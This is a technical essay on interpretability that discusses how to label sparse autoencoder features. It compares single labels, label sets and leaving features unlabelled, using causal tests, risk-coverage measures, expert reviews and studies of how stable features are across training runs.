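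The 0.87 comes from the mildest restriction. Each dictionary item started in a random direction, and training had to keep its cosine similarity to that starting point at 0.8 or more. This leaves a good deal of room to learn, because an item at the limit can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to some other useful direction (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the team fixed the encoder weights at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the test does penalise some kinds of randomness.

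The near-tie is less surprising because detection scoring measures only how well a label predicts when a feature is active. The encoder determines when that happens, and in the high-scoring version it could learn freely. The restriction applied to the dictionary items, which determine what the feature writes. A label can therefore score well on detection even though the feature's effect on the model remains partly arbitrary. The union score for a label set has the same limitation, because it also uses only the feature's activity. Adding more labels might describe that activity more fully, but it would not show what effects the feature has.

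The partly random SAEs would be a useful control for methods that give a feature several labels. If PRISM found as many distinct concepts per feature in these SAEs as in fully trained ones, the number of labels would be weak evidence about how the model organises its concepts.

The partly random version also matched the trained one on a causal test, scoring 0.73 against 0.72. This test swaps feature values to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. However, it learns which of the SAE's features to swap together, so a high score does not mean that any single label predicts its feature's effect. The score fell to about 0.6 when the dictionary items were random and completely fixed. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

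### A causal test for label sets

A researcher could test whether "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" describe separate effects by collecting new texts about each that activate the feature. They would raise and lower the activation within its normal range in each text and record which next tokens became more or less likely. A judge would then try to match each label to the changes recorded for its texts. With two labels, guessing would be right half the time.

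The test would need a control, because the judge could infer the answer from the text alone. Almost any disturbance to a passage about Socrates will change the probabilities of words about philosophy, since those words were already likely. As a control, the researcher should make changes of the same size with random features in the same texts. The label set passes only if the judge does better with the real feature.

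If the feature had the same effect in both kinds of text, it would need two labels for its inputs but only one for its output. If the effects followed no pattern, the labels would be useful for detection but not for steering.

No published study appears to have run this test on label sets written by an explainer. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* and Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope both score their labels against activations. The 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* calls tests of a feature's effect on output the most rigorous kind, but for features with several descriptions, it discusses measuring how similar the descriptions are to one another.

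The closest experiment uses categories that people had already assigned to texts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activation on one category, such as sports news. They set the neuron to zero only when its value lay between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ, and compared this with setting it to zero whatever its value. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the target category and on the others.

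| Model and texts | Always zero: target | Always zero: others | Zero in range: target | Zero in range: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |

Restricting the range did about as much damage to the target category and less to the others, though the side effects in Llama were still severe. One reason may be that the ranges are wide. If two categories have the same spread, their ranges overlap unless their means are at least five standard deviations apart. Like La Rosa and colleagues' ranges, these ranges also cannot separate concepts that activate a neuron equally. Because Haider and colleagues changed 30% or 50% of a layer's neurons at once, the results do not show what any one neuron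 does for each category.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested SAE features one at a time but did not group the texts by concept. Duan added the same amount of a feature's direction to many texts and measured the cosine similarity between the change in each text's logits and the average change. A value of 1 would mean the feature had the same effect on every text. In the final tests, the average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.88 for Pythia 70M and between 0.54 and 0.61 for GPT-2 Small, but only about 0.2 for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

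A few separate concepts would not explain a value that low. If a feature had *k* equally common effects of the same size, all at right angles to each other, the similarity would be 1/√k, or 0.71 for two effects and 0.45 for five. A similarity of 0.2 would require 25 effects. The effect may depend on details of each text that a short set of labels could not capture, or the push may have been too weak in the larger models to produce a consistent result. Grouping the texts by label and repeating the measurement would show how much of the variation the labels explain.

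## When to leave a feature unlabelled

Most labelling methods give every feature at least one label, even if none fits well. The alternative is abstention, which means deliberately giving a feature no label. The formal definition in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* allows this because it assigns each feature a set of labels that may be empty. In practice, PRISM always produces five labels, and the explainer's instructions include no option to report that a group has no pattern.

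Features can also go unlabelled without any stated policy. The scoring procedure in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) runs each feature on 50,000 text fragments and skips it if its activation varies in fewer than 20 of them, so rare features are left out of the results. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to select high-quality monosemantic features and instructs it to give a low rating to any label that lists different meanings, even if every example matches one of them. A feature with the complete and correct label "Socrates or Los Angeles" would therefore not be selected.

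*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) looked up 140 SAE features of Gemma 3 on Neuronpedia and found no label for 27 of them (19%). Readers can't tell from a blank entry whether an explainer failed to label the feature or was never run on it.

### Risk and coverage

Machine learning researchers study the choice between answering and abstaining under the name selective prediction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, apply it to language models that may decline to answer a question, and the same two measures work for labels. Let *N* be the number of features, *L* the set of features that receive a label, and *eᵢ* the error of the labels for feature *i*. Then

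coverage c = |L| / N

risk r = (1 / |L|) Σ eᵢ

where the sum runs over the labelled features only. Coverage here is feature coverage, the share of all features that receive any label. In question answering, *eᵢ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Labels are rarely completely right or wrong, so one minus the label's score is a better choice.

A researcher who ranks the features by confidence and labels the most certain ones first can record the risk at every level of coverage. The result is a risk-coverage curve, and the area under it summarises the method in one number, with lower being better:

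AURC = ∫₀¹ r(c) dc

Zhang and colleagues use an example to show why simpler scores mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second, but the second answers 72% of all questions correctly, compared with less than 5% for the first. Neither result shows which model is better at deciding when to answer. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident, so a fair comparison has both models answer the same share of questions.

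### Ten features and three policies

Suppose an SAE has ten features. Six are monosemantic, and each scores 0.9 with a single label. The other four are polysemantic, and each scores 0.5 with one label and 0.75 with a label set, using the union score. A researcher could give every feature one label, give the four polysemantic features label sets, or leave those four unlabelled.

| Policy | Feature coverage | Average score of labelled features | Average if a blank counts as 0 |
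|---|---|---|---|
| One label each | 100% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Label sets for the four | 100% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| No labels for the four | 60% | 0.90 | 0.54 |

Abstention comes first or last depending on which average the researcher reports. Ignoring blanks amounts to saying that they cost nothing, and counting them as zero treats them as the worst possible labels. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, make the value of a blank explicit. They study models that can give up partway through a reasoning problem, but their formula is general. If α is the share of blanks, *v* is the value of each blank and *S* is the average score of everything else, then

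total = αv + (1 − α)S

Abstention has a total of 0.4*v* + 0.54 for the ten features. It beats single labels if *v* is above 0.5 and beats label sets if *v* is above 0.75. These thresholds equal the scores that the four polysemantic features get under single labels and label sets, respectively. This agrees with Davidov and colleagues' rule, which is to abstain when the expected value of continuing is lower than the value of abstaining.

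If the scores are detection accuracies, a natural starting point for *v* is 0.5, because a judge with no label would guess and be right half the time. With *v* at 0.5, the four single labels are no better than blanks, but the label sets are worth having. A higher value makes sense only if a bad label does more harm than a missing one.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) makes that argument about scientific claims. It penalises wrongly supporting a claim more than wrongly rejecting one, and it doesn't penalise abstaining. Never answering would therefore avoid every penalty, so the paper minimises risk subject to a required level of coverage. The harm from a wrong label depends on how the label is used. Someone searching for a feature to study can check a doubtful label against a few texts and move on, but someone who switches a feature off because of its label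 may damage something the label left out.

The full curves add something that the table of policies hides.

| Feature coverage | Risk with single labels | Risk with label sets |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 60% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Averaged over the ten steps, the area is about 0.145 for single labels and 0.117 for label sets. At 60% coverage the two methods tie, because both keep the same six features. A researcher can therefore write label sets first, score them, and then decide which to publish and which features to leave unlabelled.

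Counting features equally may also be misleading. Suppose the four polysemantic features supply 60% of the SAE's total activation. If they are left blank, 60% of the features still have labels, but those labels cover only 40% of the activation. Weighted by activation, the average score is 0.66 with single labels and 0.81 with label sets, and the score for abstaining falls to 0.36 if blanks count as zero. Real SAEs are probably less extreme, since Zhang and Wang found that dominant features were only slightly less monosemantic than the rest.

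### The labels that passed in 2023

A score threshold can leave most neurons unlabelled. In the first large set of automatic labels, only 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had a label from GPT-4 that accounted for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation (a correlation above about 0.71). If OpenAI had published only those labels, feature coverage would have been 1.7%. It published every label with its score, so readers could choose their own threshold.

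The other 98% of neurons may still have had describable patterns. OpenAI reported that average scores rose with the capability of the explainer, and that GPT-4 still wrote worse labels than people did. Many of the labels left blank would have been out of date as soon as a better explainer appeared.

The threshold would not have selected the most useful neurons either. OpenAI found most of the well-explained ones "not very interesting", while GPT-4 gave poor explanations of many neurons that did interest the researchers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found that even labels in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own scores were unreliable. A strict threshold could therefore have removed nearly all the labels and still kept some unreliable ones.

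### Four reasons for a low score

A label can score badly because the feature responds to several clear concepts, because it has no pattern, because the explainer missed the pattern, or because the test is poor. Only the lack of a pattern is a good reason to leave the feature unlabelled permanently.

A poor test is the easiest problem to check for. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), an explainer labelled one feature of Pythia 160M five times, using a different sample from the same corpus each time. The labels were nearly the same, all about algebraic equations and the assignment of variables. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 in all five cases. With a simulation threshold of 0.5, whether the feature kept its label would have depended on the sample.

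Testing a feature on new texts can help show whether the feature or its label is at fault. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how often a feature activates on newly written texts that resemble its known activating ones. A feature that does so reliably must be responding to something those texts share, even if its label scores badly. The paper examines eight randomly chosen features with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 and label scores of 0.6 or less, and reports that such features tend to be interpretable. A minimum label score would have left these eight unlabelled. Eight other features had label scores above 0.9 but did not activate on any of the new texts, though the way the texts began may explain three of these cases.

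### What experts found in 16,384 features

The most detailed attempt to separate these causes is *DECODE*, a system that Kim, Lee, Hong and Jo built to let people check automatic labels. They applied it to all 16,384 features of one SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature came with 20 activating texts, five from each quarter of its activation range, and labels from three explainers. They scored each label with detection, fuzzing and an embedding-based test.

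Three interpretability researchers reviewed features separately. They first looked for pairs of features that split one concept arbitrarily, then judged whether the labels matched the activating texts, and finally assigned a cause to each failure. They could inspect only a small fraction by hand, so a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. The table shows the share of all features in each category.

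| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51.3% | 46.2% | 44.7% |
| Noisy activation: no coherent pattern | 43.5% | 45.0% | 46.5% |
| Explainers missed a pattern in spelling or word form | 0.4% | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| Explainers missed a topic, domain or tone | 4.5% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Arbitrary split between two features | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three experts attributed most failures to the SAE and few to the explainers. If they are right, a better explainer would help with fewer than one feature in ten, and it would be natural to leave the noisy features unlabelled or retrain the SAE.

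The figures are rough, however. Each expert assigned a final category by hand to only about 100 features and judged 18% to 24% of them noisy, about half the share in the table. The two shares are not directly comparable because the system deliberately showed the experts many ambiguous cases. The classifier was also inaccurate. One of the system's developers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled 233 of the features more slowly. Measured against those labels, the average F1 over the five categories was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' decisions and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's.

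A rule that applied fixed thresholds to the scores alone identified only 10% of noisy features and classed 58% as well explained, whereas the experts' sessions, including the classifier's decisions, identified 67% to 87%. The rule accepted an average label score of 0.35, although guessing should score about 0.5, so a stricter threshold might have caught more. Even so, the result suggests that scores alone are not a reliable basis for leaving a feature unlabelled.

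The larger problem for polysemantic features is that DECODE has no category for them, though it acknowledges that they may need one separate from noisy activation. A feature that responds to four clear concepts activates on a mixed collection of texts, so an expert who expects one pattern could easily mistake the feature for noise.

Twenty texts may also be too few to reveal a second or third concept. If a concept accounts for 10% of a feature's activating texts, the chance that it appears at most once in a random sample of 20 is

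0.9²⁰ + 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.39

An expert would then see one odd text and no pattern. In PRISM's sample of 1,000, the same concept would appear about 100 times.

DECODE's measure of agreement between explainers has a related weakness. It splits each label into phrases, groups similar phrases and scores a group higher when its phrases come from more explainers. If all three explainers write "Socrates", agreement is 1. If one writes "Socrates", one writes "Los Angeles" and one writes "Socrates or Los Angeles", agreement is 0.5. If they write "Socrates", "Los Angeles" and "proper names", and the system treats these as unrelated, agreement is 0, the same as for three meaningless guesses. Low agreement is therefore a reason to test each phrase separately as a possible member of a label set before leaving the feature unlabelled.

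People can also find a pattern because someone has suggested it. One expert read the explainers' agreed phrase, "missing", before looking at the texts for that feature, and found few matches. The expert later decided that phrases such as "citation omitted" did fit, and reclassified the feature as well explained. The developers attribute this to reading the suggestion first, which the other two experts avoided by starting with the texts. A reader could probably find support for a concept as broad as "missing" in almost any sample.

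### Features that appear in only one training run

A feature may also have a clear pattern but fail to reappear when the SAE is retrained. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 with the same data, changing only the random starting values. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called the feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had such a match and unstable if at most 5% did.

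In the main set-up, 52% of features were stable and about 10% were unstable. More training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. The design of the SAE made more difference. Unstable features made up less than 1% of a standard ReLU SAE but nearly 12% of one TopK version. The standard SAEs, however, reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Unstable features generally had worse labels, and stable ones were about 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect detection score. But some unstable features had good labels, typically ones like "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" or surnames starting with "Hart". Among labels with detection scores above 0.7, 39% of those for unstable features contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones. A few labels looked like lists of unrelated strings, including one for words starting with "Rum", "mist" and "of".

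Leaving all the unstable features unlabelled would lose relatively little. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. At those rates, about three of the 64 features active on a typical token would be unstable. The share of features with labels would fall by ten percentage points, but only about 5% of activations would go unlabelled, counting each one equally. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features.

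They argue against dismissing these features as noise, though. The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of the model's activations each time. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map using different axes, one measuring distance north and east, the other north-east and north-west. In a test on artificial data, the team put 20 of 100 known concepts in a two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

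Instability is therefore a reason to narrow a label, but not necessarily to remove it. If someone is using one particular SAE to find words beginning with "Tor", the label is accurate and useful. It would mislead only if taken as evidence that GPT-2 itself has a separate unit for those words. Labelling the whole region might describe the model better than labelling each feature or leaving each one blank, but Gerasimov and colleagues leave the recovery of individual features within these regions to future work.

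The usual tests of labels cannot detect unstable features. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, most features were unstable but many labels still had high detection scores. Checking stability requires further training runs, and few people who download an SAE will have those.

### Choosing between a label set and a blank

Each cause of a low score leaves signs that a researcher can look for, and each calls for a different response.

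| Cause | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor test | The label stays the same between samples but its score varies widely | Test it again |
| Weak explainer | A better explainer, or one that reads more texts, writes a label that passes | Replace the label |
| Several clear concepts | Separate labels each pass on new texts | Write a label set |
| No pattern | No label passes, even with more texts and several explainers | Leave a blank and record the reason |

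It generally makes sense to repeat the test first, since that takes little effort, and to leave the feature unlabelled only after the other explanations have failed. Even then, the decision is provisional, because the feature may respond to a concept that people have no word for.

The strongest argument for leaving a feature unlabelled is that labels create false confidence. A reader who sees "Socrates" has no reason to suspect that the feature also responds to Los Angeles, and five labels can look like a thorough analysis even when three of them are useless. Checking labels takes so long that most readers will simply trust them. DECODE's experts needed between 45 and 65 seconds per feature to judge its labels or assign a cause. At a minute per feature, one person would need about 273 hours to go through that SAE, which would have 81,920 labels at five per feature.

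However, leaving a feature unlabelled loses whatever the label got right. Someone searching for features related to ancient Greece would miss an unlabelled feature, but they would find one labelled "Socrates" and could then discover its other meaning by reading the texts that activate it. Unlabelled features are also likely to be disproportionately polysemantic, rare or abstract, so a catalogue with many of them gives a distorted picture of what the network represents. If its publisher reports only the average score of the remaining labels, leaving more features unlabelled will make the SAE look better. Even deleting labels at random would reduce the number of wrong ones, as Zhang and colleagues point out about wrong answers in question answering.

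The case for leaving a feature unlabelled is stronger when it has no detectable pattern, since extra labels would only add more wrong descriptions. A set of labels makes more sense if the feature responds to several clear concepts and every label has passed a test. However, researchers often can't tell which kind of feature they have until they have tried to write the labels.

A list of concepts can also express uncertainty about which one is right. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes running a labelling method on many resampled versions of the data and collecting the concepts it chooses most often. Under certain assumptions, the resulting set has a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right concept. "Socrates, Los Angeles" would then mean that one of the two is probably right, whereas in PRISM's output it means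 that both are. The guarantee assumes a single correct concept. If a feature responded to both, the method might choose Socrates on some samples and Los Angeles on others, and would present the feature's two meanings as uncertainty about one. A published list therefore needs to state whether its concepts are possible alternatives or separate meanings.

### Partial abstention

Instead of accepting or rejecting a whole label set, a researcher can partially abstain by keeping the labels that pass a test, deleting the others and reporting how much of the feature's activity remains unexplained. This unexplained share is one minus the activation coverage of the remaining labels. Suppose a feature has 100 activating texts, of which 45 mention Socrates, 30 mention Los Angeles and 25 have nothing obvious in common. Of an explainer's five labels, only "Socrates" and "Los Angeles" pass. The published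 entry would be "Socrates; Los Angeles; 25% unexplained". It might also give the unexplained share weighted by activation strength. If the feature's activation is 10 on every Socrates or Los Angeles text and 2 on the others, the unexplained texts supply only 50 of 800 units of activation, or about 6%. The two figures suggest that the feature has two main meanings and a lot of weak activity that may not matter much.

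If partial abstention worked this well for the four polysemantic features in the earlier example, the labels would cover 75% of those features' activity. The four features supply 60% of all activation, so total coverage would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.75, or 85%, compared with 40% if they were left entirely unlabelled.

The method depends on a sensible test for each label. It could use the rule from DAFI, Liu and colleagues' system for revising labels with new texts, which requires that at least 80% of texts that fit the label activate the feature and at least 80% of similar texts outside the label do not. This is stricter than requiring an average of 80%. A label with results of 100% and 70% has a harmonic mean of 82% but fails the rule, as a label that is too broad should. Like DAFI's score, the rule ignores concepts that a label leaves out, but in a label set the unexplained share already includes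 those.

The threshold also has to allow for the number of labels tried per feature. With PRISM's test, which uses ten generated texts, luck alone would give a wrong label an AUC of 0.65 or more about 5% of the time. With five independent wrong labels per feature, nearly a quarter of features with no pattern would get a label. Raising the threshold to about 0.71 would reduce the chance of this error to 1% per label and 5% per feature. Since labels borrowed from other neurons did better than that in PRISM's checks, it would be safer to score many borrowed labels and set a threshold that only 1% of them reach. More generated texts would also help, since a higher threshold with only ten texts will reject some good labels.

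Partial abstention leaves readers with more to examine than a blank does, and the unexplained share applies only to the texts in the test. A feature that is fully explained on English web pages may do something else on computer code. But partial abstention puts the gap on record, so a later researcher with a better explainer can start from the unexplained texts.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare label sets with abstention on the same features. PRISM's benchmark compares label sets with single labels but gives every feature a description. DECODE identifies features that might be better left unlabelled but does not write label sets for them. Filters such as the one in *SAEVerbalizer* remove polysemantic features before anyone can test whether several labels would have worked.

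A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write both a single label and a label set for each feature, then use one batch of texts to estimate their confidence in each description and another to measure its errors. They could then compare the policies at every level of coverage, counted both by features and by activation.

The nearest evidence comes from question answering. Zhang and colleagues split the risk at a given coverage into parts:

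r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here *r₀* is the risk if the model answers everything, *G_ans* is the gain from better answers, and *G_dis* is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. The formula also fits the ten features if average errors replace right and wrong answers. Their risk starts at 0.26. Label sets reduce it to 0.16 through better descriptions, while abstention at 60% coverage reduces it to 0.10 purely by withholding answers, since 0.26/0.6 − (0.4/0.6) × 0.5 = 0.10.

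Zhang and colleagues compared models trained to abstain with ordinary models paired with a separate check that withheld their least confident answers. When one kind of trained model declined a question, the original model would have got it wrong 84.3% of the time, averaged across nine combinations of model and dataset. The best separate check did about as well, at 84.6%. The trained model's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. For features, this would favour improving the labels first, including by writing sets of them, and then deciding which to withhold. But the researchers could measure how often abstaining was right because the questions had known answers, whereas nobody has a list of a real feature's true concepts to check against.
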